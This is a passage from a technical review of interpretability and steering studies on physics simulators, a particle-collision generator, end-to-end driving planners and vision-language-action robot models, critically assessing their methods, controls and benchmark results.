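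To find a speed direction, the researchers compared full simulations with versions that kept only every second snapshot, so the flow appeared to move twice as fast. Adding the direction made a vortex form earlier, and subtracting it made the vortex form later. If the direction really changes the speed, the steered flow should pass through the same states as the ordinary flow, only sooner. The researchers show single frames, which aren't enough to check this.

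Timing can be measured more strictly. In *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization*, Hu, Glatt and Liu (2026) studied a smaller simulator of the regular vortices behind a cylinder. Such a model often predicts the right vortices slightly too early or too late. The researchers looked for pairs of features that rise and fall a quarter of a cycle apart, like a sine and a cosine, and rotated each pair by an angle $\varphi$:

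$$\begin{pmatrix}c_1'\\c_2'\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\varphi&-\sin\varphi\\\sin\varphi&\cos\varphi\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}c_1\\c_2\end{pmatrix}.$$

A rotation by 90 degrees turns (1, 0) into (0, 1). This advances the oscillation by a quarter of a cycle without changing its strength, whereas doubling (1, 0) would only make it stronger. The target was the simulator's own prediction shifted in time, so the experiment measures control over timing, not agreement with a real flow. Rotating SAE features reduced the squared error by 26.1%, compared with 16.0% for principal components and 4.1% for the raw hidden states. Scaling features, shifting them by a constant or fixing their values either had no effect or made the predictions much worse.

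### From shear flow to a chemical reaction

Fear and colleagues then applied the averaged directions from shear flow to three other systems, adding or subtracting them with $\alpha = 0.1$. The first was Rayleigh–Bénard convection, in which a fluid heated from below and cooled from above starts to circulate. Adding the vortex direction made the circulation appear earlier and grow larger, and subtracting it reduced the circulation. When they used the full $\Delta$ instead, both adding and subtracting it increased convection and produced large pressure zones, with roughly opposite signs in the two cases.

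The second system was a compressible gas with shock fronts. The vortex direction produced more and larger rotating structures, especially along the shocks, where real vortices tend to form. The speed direction made the shocks move faster, but it also created rotation along one of them, so the two directions don't fully separate speed from rotation.

The third was the Gray–Scott system, in which two chemicals react and spread. It has no moving fluid and so no vortices in the ordinary sense. The simulation contained small travelling patches called "gliders", which the vortex direction turned into spirals. Fear and colleagues suggest that Walrus may have an abstract concept of rotation or spiralling.

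The Well also contains Gray–Scott simulations that form spirals naturally, at other reaction rates, so almost any sufficiently large push away from gliders might lead Walrus to another pattern from its training data. If steering in random directions produced spots and mazes as often as spirals, the concept of rotation would not be needed to explain the result. The steered run also kept the reaction rates for gliders, so its spirals may not solve the equations Walrus was supposed to simulate.

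Even if a direction works in several systems, the model's predictions may not generalize as widely. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five other models on eight kinds of dynamics. When the time between snapshots was outside the range used in training, the error in the hardest cases was seven to eight times as large as under familiar conditions.

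### A search for rotation in the middle of the network

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026), in *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, started without a concept. They trained a TopK SAE on hidden states of 2,816 numbers from block 20, using only shear flow. It had 22,528 features and kept 32 active. To choose which features to examine, they used enstrophy, the total squared vorticity of the flow:

$$\mathcal{E}=\int\omega^2\,dA.$$

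The vorticity $\omega$ measures how fast the fluid spins around each point, and the enstrophy is the integral of $\omega^2$ over the area of the flow. A patch of 2 square metres with a vorticity of 3 per second contributes 18 to the enstrophy, while a patch with half the vorticity and twice the area contributes 9. A straight boundary between two layers of fluid sliding past each other also has vorticity, so a flow can have high enstrophy without containing any vortices.

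For each time step, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald added up a feature's activation over all 32 × 32 positions. They then calculated the rank correlation, which compares only the order of values, between this total and the enstrophy. In their reference simulation, the best feature had a correlation of 0.85. To estimate what chance would produce, they shuffled the enstrophy values 100 times, and 99% of the resulting correlations were below 0.30. About 10% of all features exceeded this threshold, although another count in the same paper gives 6%. They conclude that a correlation with enstrophy is not enough to identify the important features.

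The physics of the flow gives a further reason for doubt, which they don't discuss. In a two-dimensional flow that nothing stirs from outside, enstrophy can only fall:

$$\frac{d\mathcal{E}}{dt}=-2\nu\int|\nabla\omega|^2\,dA\le 0.$$

If enstrophy falls at every step, ranking the steps by enstrophy is the same as ranking them in time order. Every feature that fades during the simulation will then score well, whatever it represents. Shuffling removes this steady decline, so the 0.30 threshold is too lenient. Comparing feature activation with vorticity across locations at a single time step would avoid the problem.

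Rosenfeld and Sonnewald looked at maps of the features. At step 15, the ten highest-ranking features across all simulations were active in strikingly similar places in two simulations with different Reynolds numbers. For example, feature 8245 marked the same kind of column between the sliding layers in both. The patterns had diverged by the later steps, and features often changed completely from one examined step to the next. In a third simulation, even the highest-ranking features showed no clear pattern. The researchers can't rule out that the instability comes from the SAE or from their choice of layer.

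They also compared Walrus's one-step predictions with the numerical simulation. The errors were invisible on a map of the reference simulation but appeared when they split the flow's energy by scale. Walrus gave too little energy to patterns that repeat about 8 to 15 times across the domain and too much to smaller ones. Fear and colleagues judged their steered flows by eye, so they may have missed similar errors.

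### How both results can be true

| | Fear and colleagues | Rosenfeld and Sonnewald |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Last block | Block 20 of 40 |
| Source of the direction | Average difference between two labelled groups | SAE trained without labels |
| Prediction | Rollout | One step from a simulated state |
| Test | Steering | Correlation and activation maps |
| Standard of success | A visible change of the intended kind | The same role at different times and in different simulations |

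A vortex may be spread over many features. If one feature marks its left edge, another its right edge and a third an early stage of its growth, none of them follows the vortex from beginning to end. The average difference between flows with and without vortices would combine all these features, so it could steer the flow even though no single feature has a stable meaning. Cyclones in GraphCast also involve several features.

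It is also possible that block 20 has no general vortex direction and steering works because the last block is so close to the output. In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) show how much the location can matter in Poseidon-B, a fluid model with 158 million parameters. They located energy and momentum with linear probes, replaced the hidden state's value along the probe's direction with the value from another input, and checked whether the predicted next state changed to match.

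At the narrowest point of the network, the probes explained 92% of the variance, but the response to the replacement had a correlation of 0.06 with the change in the quantity. At a layer next to the output, the correlation for momentum was 0.36. Liao and Cao attribute this higher correlation to arithmetic, because total momentum is a sum of the velocities that the model outputs. They warn that replacing one direction can miss other copies of the same information, so the low correlation at the narrowest point doesn't prove that the model ignores energy and momentum.

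A high correlation at block 20 of Walrus is therefore weak evidence that the model uses enstrophy. Similarly, an effect at the last block only weakly supports the claim that earlier blocks compute with vortices. Injecting the vortex direction and scaling the SAE features, both at block 20, would connect the two studies. Fear and colleagues leave comparing layers to future work.

### Steering a particle's mass

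The orbit study showed that accurate predictions don't prove that a model follows a physical law. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Can Data-Driven Dynamics Reveal Hidden Physics?*, found the same for waves, where theory gives the exact influence of each starting point on the result. One model had a lower error than another (2.77% against 3.00%) but matched the true pattern of influence less well. Steering experiments also need to be compared with theory, and there is an example of this in particle physics.

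Urquía-Calderón, Kato and colleagues (2026), in *Who Moved My Z Boson?*, studied ShellFlow, a model with 3 million parameters that generates artificial particle collisions. It learned from data recorded at the Large Hadron Collider. In some collisions a short-lived particle called the Z boson decays into two muons, and physicists can calculate its mass from the muons' energies $E_+$ and $E_-$ and the angle $\theta$ between them:

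$$m^2=2E_+E_-(1-\cos\theta).$$

Two muons that fly apart in opposite directions with 45.6 GeV each together have an invariant mass of 91.2 GeV, the mass of the Z boson. Across many collisions, Z decays produce a peak at this value in the distribution of masses.

The researchers calculated how a small change in the hidden states would affect the mass at each of the 200 steps in which ShellFlow generates a collision. From this they chose directions to which pairs near the Z peak respond strongly and other pairs weakly. They could then predict the steered mass before running the experiment:

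$$M(\alpha)=M(0)\,e^{0.122\,\alpha}.$$

ShellFlow's unsteered peak is at 90.6 GeV, so $\alpha=1$ should move it to 102.3 GeV. For $\alpha$ from −3 to 3, the measured mass ranged from 62 to 131 GeV and stayed within 5% of the prediction.

Some shift was certain because the researchers derived the directions from the mass. ShellFlow's training had also included an extra term that rewarded realistic masses. The controls are more informative. For $\alpha$ between −1 and 1, the distribution below 60 GeV changed by less than 4% on average. Random directions of the same length left the Z peak at 89 to 92 GeV and disturbed the rest of the distribution more. The muons' sideways momentum tracked half the steered mass, as the decay requires, though this almost follows from the mass formula when the muons fly apart in opposite directions.

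The steering failed a check on the width of the peak. If every pair responded equally, the width would grow in proportion to the mass, by 13% at $\alpha=1$. It grew considerably more, which the researchers attribute to unequal responses among the pairs. Judged only by the peak's position, the steering would have looked successful. Removing the direction made the peak about 18% broader, compared with 1–4% for random directions. ShellFlow therefore uses the direction, but it can still produce a Z peak without it.

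Urquía-Calderón and colleagues first tried Fear and colleagues' method, which uses the difference between average hidden states. This changed the distribution of masses, but not in a way they could interpret physically. The result shows that a direction found this way can have a clear effect without controlling the intended quantity. It doesn't refute the vortex result, because ShellFlow is a very different model from Walrus.

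A physical law can also give the right answer for inputs that nobody has recorded. *LAWFUL* (Chen, Parker and Arora, 2026) examined a transformer that predicts a radar signal from the movements of a walking person. The Doppler law is $f=2v/\lambda$, where $f$ is the frequency shift, $v$ is the speed towards the radar and $\lambda$ is the radar's wavelength. If every part of the body approaches 10% faster, the average shift should therefore rise by 10%. The researchers scaled the movements this way and looked for the components responsible for the correct response. Half of the model's 18 components reproduced 91% of its agreement with the law.

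### Laws that a steered fluid should obey

Fear and colleagues acknowledge that the physical realism of their steered flows is an open problem. They note that it is hard to say what a plausible result looks like when the aim is to create something that should not be there. MacMillan and Ouellette faced the same difficulty with steered hurricanes in GraphCast and used physical consistency checks.

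Steering can add vortices to a shear flow, much as a spoon stirs them into water, but the fluid still can't be compressed, so the steered velocities have to satisfy $\nabla\cdot u=0$. If the horizontal velocity rises by 0.3 across a small square, the vertical velocity has to fall by 0.3 from the bottom to the top. The unsteered model will not satisfy this perfectly either, so the useful measure is how much violation steering adds, compared with how much a random push of the same size adds.

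The other equations apply again once the steering stops. Researchers could steer Walrus for a few steps, pass the resulting flow to an ordinary numerical solver, and let both continue from there. From then on, enstrophy must not rise. If their results matched, the steering would have created a vortex that then behaved like a real one. If the vortex persisted in only one of them, the steering would have changed only the appearance of the flow.

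## Driving models that choose a path

No equation gives the right path through a junction, so driving models learn from recordings of human drivers, and developers mostly test them on recordings too. In 2026, two groups trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on such models and found features that affect braking and the choice of path. One group raised a model's benchmark score by about a fifth by removing three features. This doesn't show that the model would drive better, because the car also made less progress and, in the benchmark, a model's mistakes don't change its next camera image.

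### From camera image to chosen path

Traditional self-driving software has separate modules for detecting objects, predicting their movement and planning a path. If the car fails to brake for a cyclist, an engineer can check whether the cyclist is on the list of detected objects, which suggests whether the fault is in the detector or a later module. An end-to-end model replaces the modules with one network that goes from camera images to a path, so engineers can no longer test each stage separately. According to *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026), developers usually try to fix such a model by changing the training data and retraining it, guided mainly by guesses.

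Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, built a small end-to-end planner to study, the Simple Monocular Trajectory Scorer (SMTS). It receives an image from one front camera, the car's motion over the past four seconds and a route instruction (left, right or straight on). It then chooses a path as follows:

1. A pretrained image network turns the picture into 32 × 32 hidden states, one for each part of the image.
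2. A separate hidden state, called the query, starts with only the past motion and the route instruction. Four transformer blocks add information from the image.
3. A small network turns the final query into 50 candidate sequences of acceleration and turning rate, each covering five seconds.
4. Another small network estimates how far each candidate path lies from the one the human driver took. SMTS picks the path with the lowest estimate.

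Between the third and fourth steps, a simple model of a moving car converts the controls into positions:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+v_t\cos\theta_t\,\Delta t,\quad y_{t+1}=y_t+v_t\sin\theta_t\,\Delta t,\quad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\omega_t\Delta t,\quad v_{t+1}=\max(v_t+a_t\Delta t,\,0).$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $\theta$ the heading, $a$ the acceleration, $\omega$ the turning rate and $\Delta t$ a quarter of a second. A car travelling at 8 metres per second that brakes steadily at 2 metres per second squared stops after 17 metres. Without braking, it would cover 40 metres in the five seconds.

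Gagvani and colleagues trained SMTS on 250,000 examples from a Waymo dataset of unusual driving situations. Its chosen paths were 1.40 metres from the human driver's on average, compared with 1.48–1.50 metres for three other planners. But the path it chose ranked 16.7th on average among the 50 candidates. SMTS often generates a better path than the one it selects, so an engineer would have to examine the scoring as well as the query.

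### The route instruction and the camera image

The researchers trained one SAE on the query after each block. The last SAE had 384 features, the same as the number of values in the query, and kept 24 active. They then linked features that tended to be active in the same scenes, which produced four clusters of 64, 36, 34 and 27 features. One cluster was most active when the car was standing still or going straight at low speed, another when it was going straight at high speed, and the other two in left and right turns.

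Assigning each scene to its most active cluster recovered the route instruction with 98.3% accuracy. This is weak evidence of scene understanding, because the planner's query contains the route instruction and the car's speed from the start. A planner that ignored the camera could therefore produce the same four clusters. The large number of straight-on scenes also raises the overall accuracy. Accuracy was 99.8% for those scenes, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns, which implies that 78–89% of all scenes were straight on and that always answering "straight on" would have been right that often.

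In a second, more direct analysis, Gagvani and colleagues ran SMTS on 9,000 images, each with all three route instructions and two motion histories, one for a stationary car and one for a car moving at about 6 metres per second. They divided the variance in the SAE features among the inputs. The image alone accounted for 14.3%, and its interactions with the other inputs for 18.5%. A feature that responds to a red light only when the route goes straight on would contribute to an interaction. The route instruction, the motion history and the combination of the two accounted for the other 67%.

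The query therefore contains information from the camera, though the exact shares depend on the inputs chosen. If the two speeds had been closer, the share for motion would have been smaller and the share for the image larger. The analysis also counts every visual difference, including the weather, so it can't show that SMTS responds to the parts of the scene that matter for driving.

To test how particular objects affect the chosen path, the researchers edited the images and left the other inputs unchanged. A vision-language model proposed a plausible edit for 615 of 1,000 scenes, and an image generator made the edits. In one example, turning a green light red changed the path from driving on to a full stop. In another, adding a stop sign shortened the path. These are selected examples. In a third, a clearly visible new stop sign made little difference. The generator sometimes changed other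 things too, as when an edit that added a stop sign also distorted the scene and deleted parked cars.

### Making the planner brake

If a feature detects a reason to stop, strengthening it should make the car brake even when the image stays the same. Gagvani and colleagues increased each feature's activation in the 64 scenes where it was naturally most active, then reran SMTS to generate and score its paths again. The best braking feature increased braking in all 64 scenes, by an average of 0.72 standard deviations at the highest setting. Steering the path's curvature worked less well, and the best feature for it had a consistent effect in only 64% of scenes.

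These features were the best of 340, and the study did not test pushes in random directions for comparison. The researchers also ran a fairer test covering many features. For red lights, stop signs and pedestrians, they compared how each of the most responsive features reacted to the edit with how strengthening it affected braking. The two effects had the same sign, positive or negative, in 61% of cases, where guessing would give about 50%, and their correlation was 0.172. A feature's response to a stop sign is therefore a weak predictor of whether the feature makes the car brake. Gagvani and colleagues acknowledge that some visually responsive features "do not translate cleanly into braking behavior".

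The SAE features also helped improve the planner. A small additional network, called an adapter, used them to correct the scores of the 50 paths. The average error of the chosen path fell by 3.44%, and its average rank improved from 16.7 to 15.6. An adapter that received the original query instead cut the error by 2.74%. Another adapter, whose encoder was the same size but started untrained and was trained with the rest of the adapter, cut it by 2.86%.

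Most of the gain therefore comes from adding an adapter, with or without an SAE. The SAE adapter reduces the 1.40-metre error by about 5 centimetres, and the adapter without an SAE reduces it by about 4. The SAE computes its features from the query, so it can't add information, but it may make that information easier to learn from. Repeating the training with several random seeds would show whether the one-centimetre difference is reliable.

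### From features to separate scores

SMTS gives each path a single score, so you can't tell from a bad score what is wrong with the path. Motzkus and Bernhard studied two planners, GTRS and iPad. GTRS has separate output heads for collisions, staying on the drivable area, obeying traffic lights, progress and other criteria. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) explains that GTRS scores both a fixed set of paths and new ones that it generates by denoising. iPad refines its own set of candidate paths and mainly predicts an overall score.

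Motzkus and Bernhard placed their SAE just before the scoring module, where the planner has one hidden state for each candidate path. The same feature can therefore be active for one path through a scene and inactive for another. They named each feature by looking at the scenes that activated it most. Several features responded to a car ahead but differed in how sensitive they were to its distance, type and colour.

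They then linked features to GTRS's output heads in three stages:

1. Attribution patching estimates the effect of every feature $i$ on every head $f_h$ from the gradient, which measures how the score responds to a tiny change:
$$\alpha_{h,i}=\frac{\partial f_h}{\partial z_i}\,(z_i-\bar z_i),$$
where $z_i$ is the feature's activation and $\bar z_i$ its average over the data.
2. Activation patching tests the leading candidates exactly. It sets one feature to its average, runs the scoring again and records how much each score changes.
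3. Pruning keeps only the links whose effect exceeds a chosen fraction of the strongest effect on the same head. The remaining links form the circuit.

The first stage saves time because one gradient calculation covers all the features, whereas the exact test needs a separate run for each. But the estimate can fail badly when a score is close to its maximum. Suppose a head computes $1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the activation of a feature, and this activation is 6 with an average of 0. Setting the feature to its average lowers the score from 0.998 to 0.5, a change of almost 0.5. The gradient at 6 is 0.0025, so attribution patching predicts a change of 0.015. A feature that the first stage underestimates this much may never reach the exact test.

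The circuit for the "car ahead" features included links to every head, including the one for traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that GTRS has learned a correlation between stationary cars ahead and red lights. This would be a real fault if it led the planner to run a red light on an empty road. The circuit alone can't show how serious the problem is. Pruning compares each effect with the strongest one on the same head, so even a head that hardly responds keeps at least one link. More reassuringly, the same features affected the collision scores much more strongly for paths that would hit the car in front.

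Their analysis also found that the iPad planner apparently does not use its rear camera, a fault that can be explained without interpreting any features. Removing that camera's image left the SAE activations unchanged, and there was no measurable gradient from the prediction back to the camera.

### A higher score from removing three features

Motzkus and Bernhard looked in GTRS's circuits for features that might cause errors. Feature 177 had a negative influence on several heads, and features 59 and 71 were closely correlated with it. The researchers set all three to zero and scored the resulting paths on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. Its current score, the EPDMS, is

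$$\mathrm{EPDMS}=\underbrace{\mathrm{NC}\cdot\mathrm{DAC}\cdot\mathrm{DDC}\cdot\mathrm{TLC}}_{\text{penalties}}\times\frac{5\,\mathrm{EP}+5\,\mathrm{TTC}+2\,\mathrm{LK}+2\,\mathrm{HC}+2\,\mathrm{EC}}{16}.$$

The penalties cover at-fault collisions, the drivable area, driving direction and traffic lights. The average covers progress (EP), time to collision (TTC), lane keeping and two measures of comfort. Higher is better for all of them.

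| Measure | SAE inserted | Three features removed |
|---|---|---|
| EPDMS | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The unmodified planner, without an SAE, scored 0.524, so the real gain is 0.069, not the 0.096 in the table. Traffic-light compliance rose by only 0.0002, though Motzkus and Bernhard list it among the improvements in their introduction. It was already almost perfect, partly because a scene without a traffic light counts as full compliance.

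Progress fell by about 16%, but the formula gives this loss less weight than the gain in the drivable-area score. A loss of 0.10 in progress lowers the weighted average by only 0.03, while the improvement in the drivable-area score multiplies the result by 1.17. Motzkus and Bernhard describe the altered planner as more conservative, and their examples show it replacing fast, risky paths with moderate ones. Removing the three features may have corrected a specific error or simply made the car slower.

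The researchers report the scores on NAVSIM's evaluation data and describe no separate scenes for choosing the features. If they chose the features using the same scenes, the gain on new scenes would probably be smaller. They also didn't remove random groups of three features for comparison.

That comparison matters because inserting a different SAE changes the score a lot. Five TopK SAEs of different sizes gave scores from 0.418 to 0.552 with no features removed. The highest was 0.028 above the unmodified planner's score, two-fifths of the gain from removing the three features. Reconstruction error can evidently improve GTRS's choices by accident, so a higher score after removing features is weak evidence that those features were harmful.

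### Objects that should not affect the path

Neither SAE study had an independent standard for which parts of a scene ought to matter. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, tried to get one from geometry. They examined SparseDrive, an end-to-end planner that still keeps a separate hidden state for each detected object. This allowed them to delete one object at a time and measure how far the planned path moved. They divided each object's effect by the largest in the scene to get its influence $\tilde I$, and calculated how plausibly it could affect the car:

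$$\rho=c\cdot\max(\pi,\tau)\cdot\omega.$$

Here $c$ is the detector's confidence, $\pi$ measures whether the object is in the car's way or about to be, $\tau$ rises as a collision gets closer, and $\omega$ is a weight for the type of object. In its basic form, the audit flags an object if $\tilde I(1-\rho)$ exceeds 0.5, but never if $\rho$ is 0.6 or more. For an object with influence $\tilde I = 0.84$ and plausibility $\rho = 0.06$, the result is 0.79, so the audit would flag it.

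Those figures are the averages for mailboxes in an artificial test, in which Guo and colleagues programmed a simple planner to brake for roadside mailboxes. The audit detected such built-in errors with an F1 score of 0.92, compared with 0.50 for a method that used only influence. The test favours the audit because the audit measures whether objects are in the car's path, and nearly all the irrelevant objects were outside it. On a real road, a child standing still on the pavement would also get a $\rho$ of about zero, although a careful driver would slow down.

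On 81 frames from the nuScenes driving dataset, relevant objects affected SparseDrive's path 9.5 times as much as irrelevant ones on average (0.046 against 0.005). The most influential irrelevant object in each frame had an average effect of 0.048, which Guo and colleagues stress is as large as that of a typical relevant object. But this compares the largest of about 40 values with an average, and the largest would stand out even if irrelevant objects had only small random effects.

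Deleting the flagged objects increased the average distance from the human driver's path from 0.89 to 0.96 metres. Guo and colleagues conclude that this measure can't detect whether a planner relies on the wrong objects. But the result would look much the same if the deletions hadn't helped. To distinguish between these explanations, they would have to let the planner drive, which they leave to future work.

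### Why a better score may not mean better driving

In an open-loop test, the planner always starts from a position that a human driver reached. When it drives by itself, each action changes the next camera image, and other drivers react to what it does. If it turns slightly too late, it receives a view that may be rare in its training data, and its next plan may be worse.

NAVSIM deals with only part of this. Its first version scores a four-second plan made from one recorded moment, and its second also scores plans made from artificial views near the position the human driver reached. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which introduced the second version, found that its scores correlate strongly with results from a closed-loop simulator, in which the planner's actions affect what follows. But the artificial views don't depend on the planner's first plan, so the planner's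 errors still can't build up.

A planner can even do well on NAVSIM without a current camera image. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) took DrivoR, one of the planners that SMTS outperformed, and replaced its camera images with hidden states stored from earlier drives at the same place. The stored states contain the road layout but not the current traffic. The score fell only from 93.7 to 91.1 on the first version of NAVSIM and from 46.7 to 45.0 on the second. On Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in a simulator, the share of routes completed without a violation fell from 30.5% to 9.5%. The planner without current images drove more cautiously and relied on the car's initial motion, which often revealed that the human driver was already braking. A higher NAVSIM score therefore doesn't establish that a planner reacts better to other road users.

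Removing the three features from GTRS improved collision avoidance but reduced progress, and the lost progress also matters more in closed-loop tests. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight planners' published results on NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. The overall NAVSIM score predicted the closed-loop ranking well (rank correlation 0.90). Among its parts, progress was the best predictor (0.83), while collision avoidance reached only 0.45.

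The comparison includes only eight planners, and all of them scored between 97.8 and 99.5 for avoiding collisions, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. Wang and colleagues attribute the role of progress to Bench2Drive's penalties for slow driving. But the version of the driving score they used counts slow driving separately, so those penalties can't be the main reason.

Planners can do much worse at junction turns in closed-loop simulators than on NAVSIM. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) collected 269 turns from three closed-loop simulators with realistic images. On NAVSIM, four leading planners succeeded in 86–95% of turns. In the simulators, six planners passed an average of 36%, even under a more lenient rule, while replays of the human drivers passed 88–100%. Most failures didn't involve another vehicle, and the cars often left the road.

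To find the cause, Gao and colleagues changed the car's heading or position instead of the hidden states. On turns that three planners normally passed, they rotated the car by 4° at the entrance to the junction. Rotating it in the more harmful direction made the planners fail 3 of 17, 5 of 27 and 14 of 44 turns respectively. Moving the car 5 centimetres sideways caused one failure in 176 runs, but this is a much smaller disturbance, since a car pointing 4° off course drifts that far within a metre of travel.

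They also took the turns that had failed and rotated each planned path to correct the car's heading error, which was typically less than 2°. This rescued 36 of 71 turns, while rotating the plans by the same angle in a random direction rescued three. Small heading errors therefore cause many of the failures, even though they would barely change the average distance from a recorded path.

The simulators are also useful for studying a planner's internals. Gao and colleagues drove each turn in one simulator from eight slightly different starting positions. For most planners, between 23% and 41% of the turns succeeded from some starts and failed from others, and the successful and failed drives usually looked alike until the car entered the junction. Researchers could copy hidden states from a successful drive into a failing one at that moment, then let the planner continue. If the car completed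 the turn, they would have located the information that the failing drive lacked, in a test where the planner's mistakes affect the rest of the drive.

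## Robot models that turn images and instructions into movement

A vision-language-action (VLA) model receives camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the white mug on the plate", and outputs movements for a robot arm. Developers build these models from language models that can also process images, so researchers can apply interpretability methods for language models with few changes. After steering a model, they can also run the robot and count how often it finishes its task, which the SAE studies of driving planners did not do. Steering has changed how high an arm lifts objects, how it grasps them and which object it picks up. However, most of this work changes the language model, and several leading VLA models produce their movements in a separate module.

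### From a language model to a movement

Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, distinguish two designs. In one, used by the open-source OpenVLA model with 7 billion weights, the language model outputs the movement itself. OpenVLA divides the range of each quantity into 256 bins and predicts seven bins in sequence: three for the arm's change in position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. If a quantity runs from −1 to 1, each bin is about 0.008 wide.

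π0 and π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, add a second transformer called the action expert. In π0.5 it has 300 million weights and 18 layers, and each layer can read hidden states from the matching layer of the language model. The expert produces 50 successive movements at a time by flow matching, a form of denoising. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, describe the training. The expert receives a mixture of noise $x_0$ and a recorded movement $x_1$,

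$$x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,x_1,$$

and learns to predict the velocity $x_1-x_0$. If the noise is 0.2 and the recorded value is 1, the velocity is 0.8, and ten steps of 0.08 lead from one to the other. A variant, π0-FAST, has no action expert and outputs tokens, as OpenVLA does.

OpenVLA's language model outputs the movement itself, so steering that model affects the movement directly. In π0.5, a separate action expert outputs the movement, and steering the language model affects it only through what the action expert receives from that model.

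### Speed and height in feed-forward layers

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, were the first to steer VLA models through their hidden states. They used the feed-forward layers, whose output is a weighted sum of fixed directions:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\sum_i f_i(x)\,w_i.$$

Applying the language model's output head to a direction $w_i$ gives a score for every token, and the highest-scoring tokens suggest what the direction means. For one direction in the language model behind π0, the top tokens were "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys". The researchers collected directions whose top tokens relate to words such as "fast", "slow" or "up", then fixed their activations $f_i$ at a chosen value while the robot worked.

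Researchers tested OpenVLA on ten long tasks in LIBERO, a simulator of tabletop tasks. Steering with the "fast" directions moved the end of the arm 27.7% farther on average than steering with the "slow" ones. This comparison doesn't show whether either kind of steering changed the movement relative to the unsteered model. Directions for "up" produced larger average shifts when applied in late layers than in early ones (0.086 and 0.007), but the researchers measured these shifts along the y axis. Buurmeijer and colleagues use z for vertical movement in LIBERO, so the test may have measured a sideways shift.

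The experiment on a physical UR5 arm had better controls. The researchers fine-tuned π0-FAST on 75 recordings of the arm carrying a toy penguin at different heights, and on 120 of it carrying a toy seal at different speeds. Over ten runs each, steering with the "low" directions gave the lowest paths, and steering with the "slow" directions gave the smallest movements. Steering with the "high", "fast" or random directions changed little. Adding a word such as "low" to the instruction had less effect than steering.

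In the speed test, the computer calculated the steered movements while the arm carried out the unsteered ones, so only the height test was closed-loop. The main results include heights and distances but not task success rates, so they don't show whether a slower or lower arm still completed the task.

In both models, the language model itself outputs the action tokens, so this steering acts directly on the network that produces the movement. The same naming method would not work in π0.5's action expert, because it outputs velocities instead of tokens and its directions therefore have no words attached.

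### Copying one task into another

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, intervened in the action expert. Their study covers five VLA models and more than 420,000 rollouts. In the main experiment, they recorded hidden states while π0.5 did one task, then wrote them into the expert while the robot was in a different scene with a different instruction. In 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, the robot's movements resembled the recorded task more than the instructed one. The robot completed the instructed task in only 2.6% of episodes, compared with 88–93% without the intervention.

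Grant and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned vision-language-action (VLA) models replay movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace. For π0.5, however, their choice of layers makes the result almost inevitable. They overwrote all 50 action positions with recorded states in the expert's last two layers, which leaves little more than the output head to run. If each recorded state enters at the denoising step it came from, the output head computes the recorded velocities again, whatever the camera shows. Random directions of the same size reproduced the recorded task no more often than chance, but that would also happen if the output head were only recomputing recorded velocities.

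The same problem affects the test on a physical UR10e arm. The researchers moved the target object 10–15 cm, but under the intervention the arm still went to the recorded position in all 50 trials. They had also reused the recorded starting noise, so the expert should have output almost exactly the recorded movements. Without the intervention, the arm went to the object's new position, which is evidence that this model does more than replay fixed coordinates.

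Tests that don't alter the hidden states support the conclusion better. Grant and colleagues cite a benchmark in which moving the objects slightly reduced the success rate of OpenVLA and π0 to zero and that of π0.5 to at most 38%. Their own experiment would be fairer if it copied states into an early layer of the expert, because the later layers could still respond to the new scene.

### An accurate average that stopped the robot

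Grant and colleagues also trained more than 520 SAEs and found that a common shortcut, averaging the hidden states over positions before training the SAE, can ruin a robot's behaviour. Unmodified, π0.5 completed 89.9% of its LIBERO tasks. It completed 81% when an SAE reconstructed each action position separately, but only 3% when the SAE reconstructed the average, even though the averaging SAE explained more than 95% of the variance.

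Each of the 50 positions stands for a different moment in the coming movement. Suppose four positions hold the gripper commands 0, 0, 1 and 1, meaning stay open and then close. Their average is 0.5. An SAE can reproduce 0.5 perfectly, but writing it back into all four positions leaves the gripper half closed throughout. A reconstruction score computed on averages can't detect this loss, because it happens before the SAE receives its input.

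Averaging reduced OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with continuous output, from 80% to 7%. It made almost no difference to a smaller model, SmolVLA (67% and 66%). OpenVLA-OFT no longer failed when the researchers added the SAE's output as a correction to the original states instead of replacing them. The paper is inconsistent about two other models, X-VLA and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5. It reports that averaging did no harm, but also that inserting the SAE as a correction removed the harm.

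SAEs disrupted the original OpenVLA, which has binned output, even more. Inserting one at any layer but the last reduced task success to zero, although the SAEs explained 87–96% of the variance. Grant and colleagues attribute this to the bins, because a small error can change which bin scores highest, and later bins then depend on the wrong choice. But moving to a neighbouring bin changes the movement by less than 1% of its range, so the harmful errors were probably jumps to distant bins. OpenVLA-OFT also differs from OpenVLA in ways other than output format, so it is hard to tell whether the bins are the cause.

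### General and memorised features

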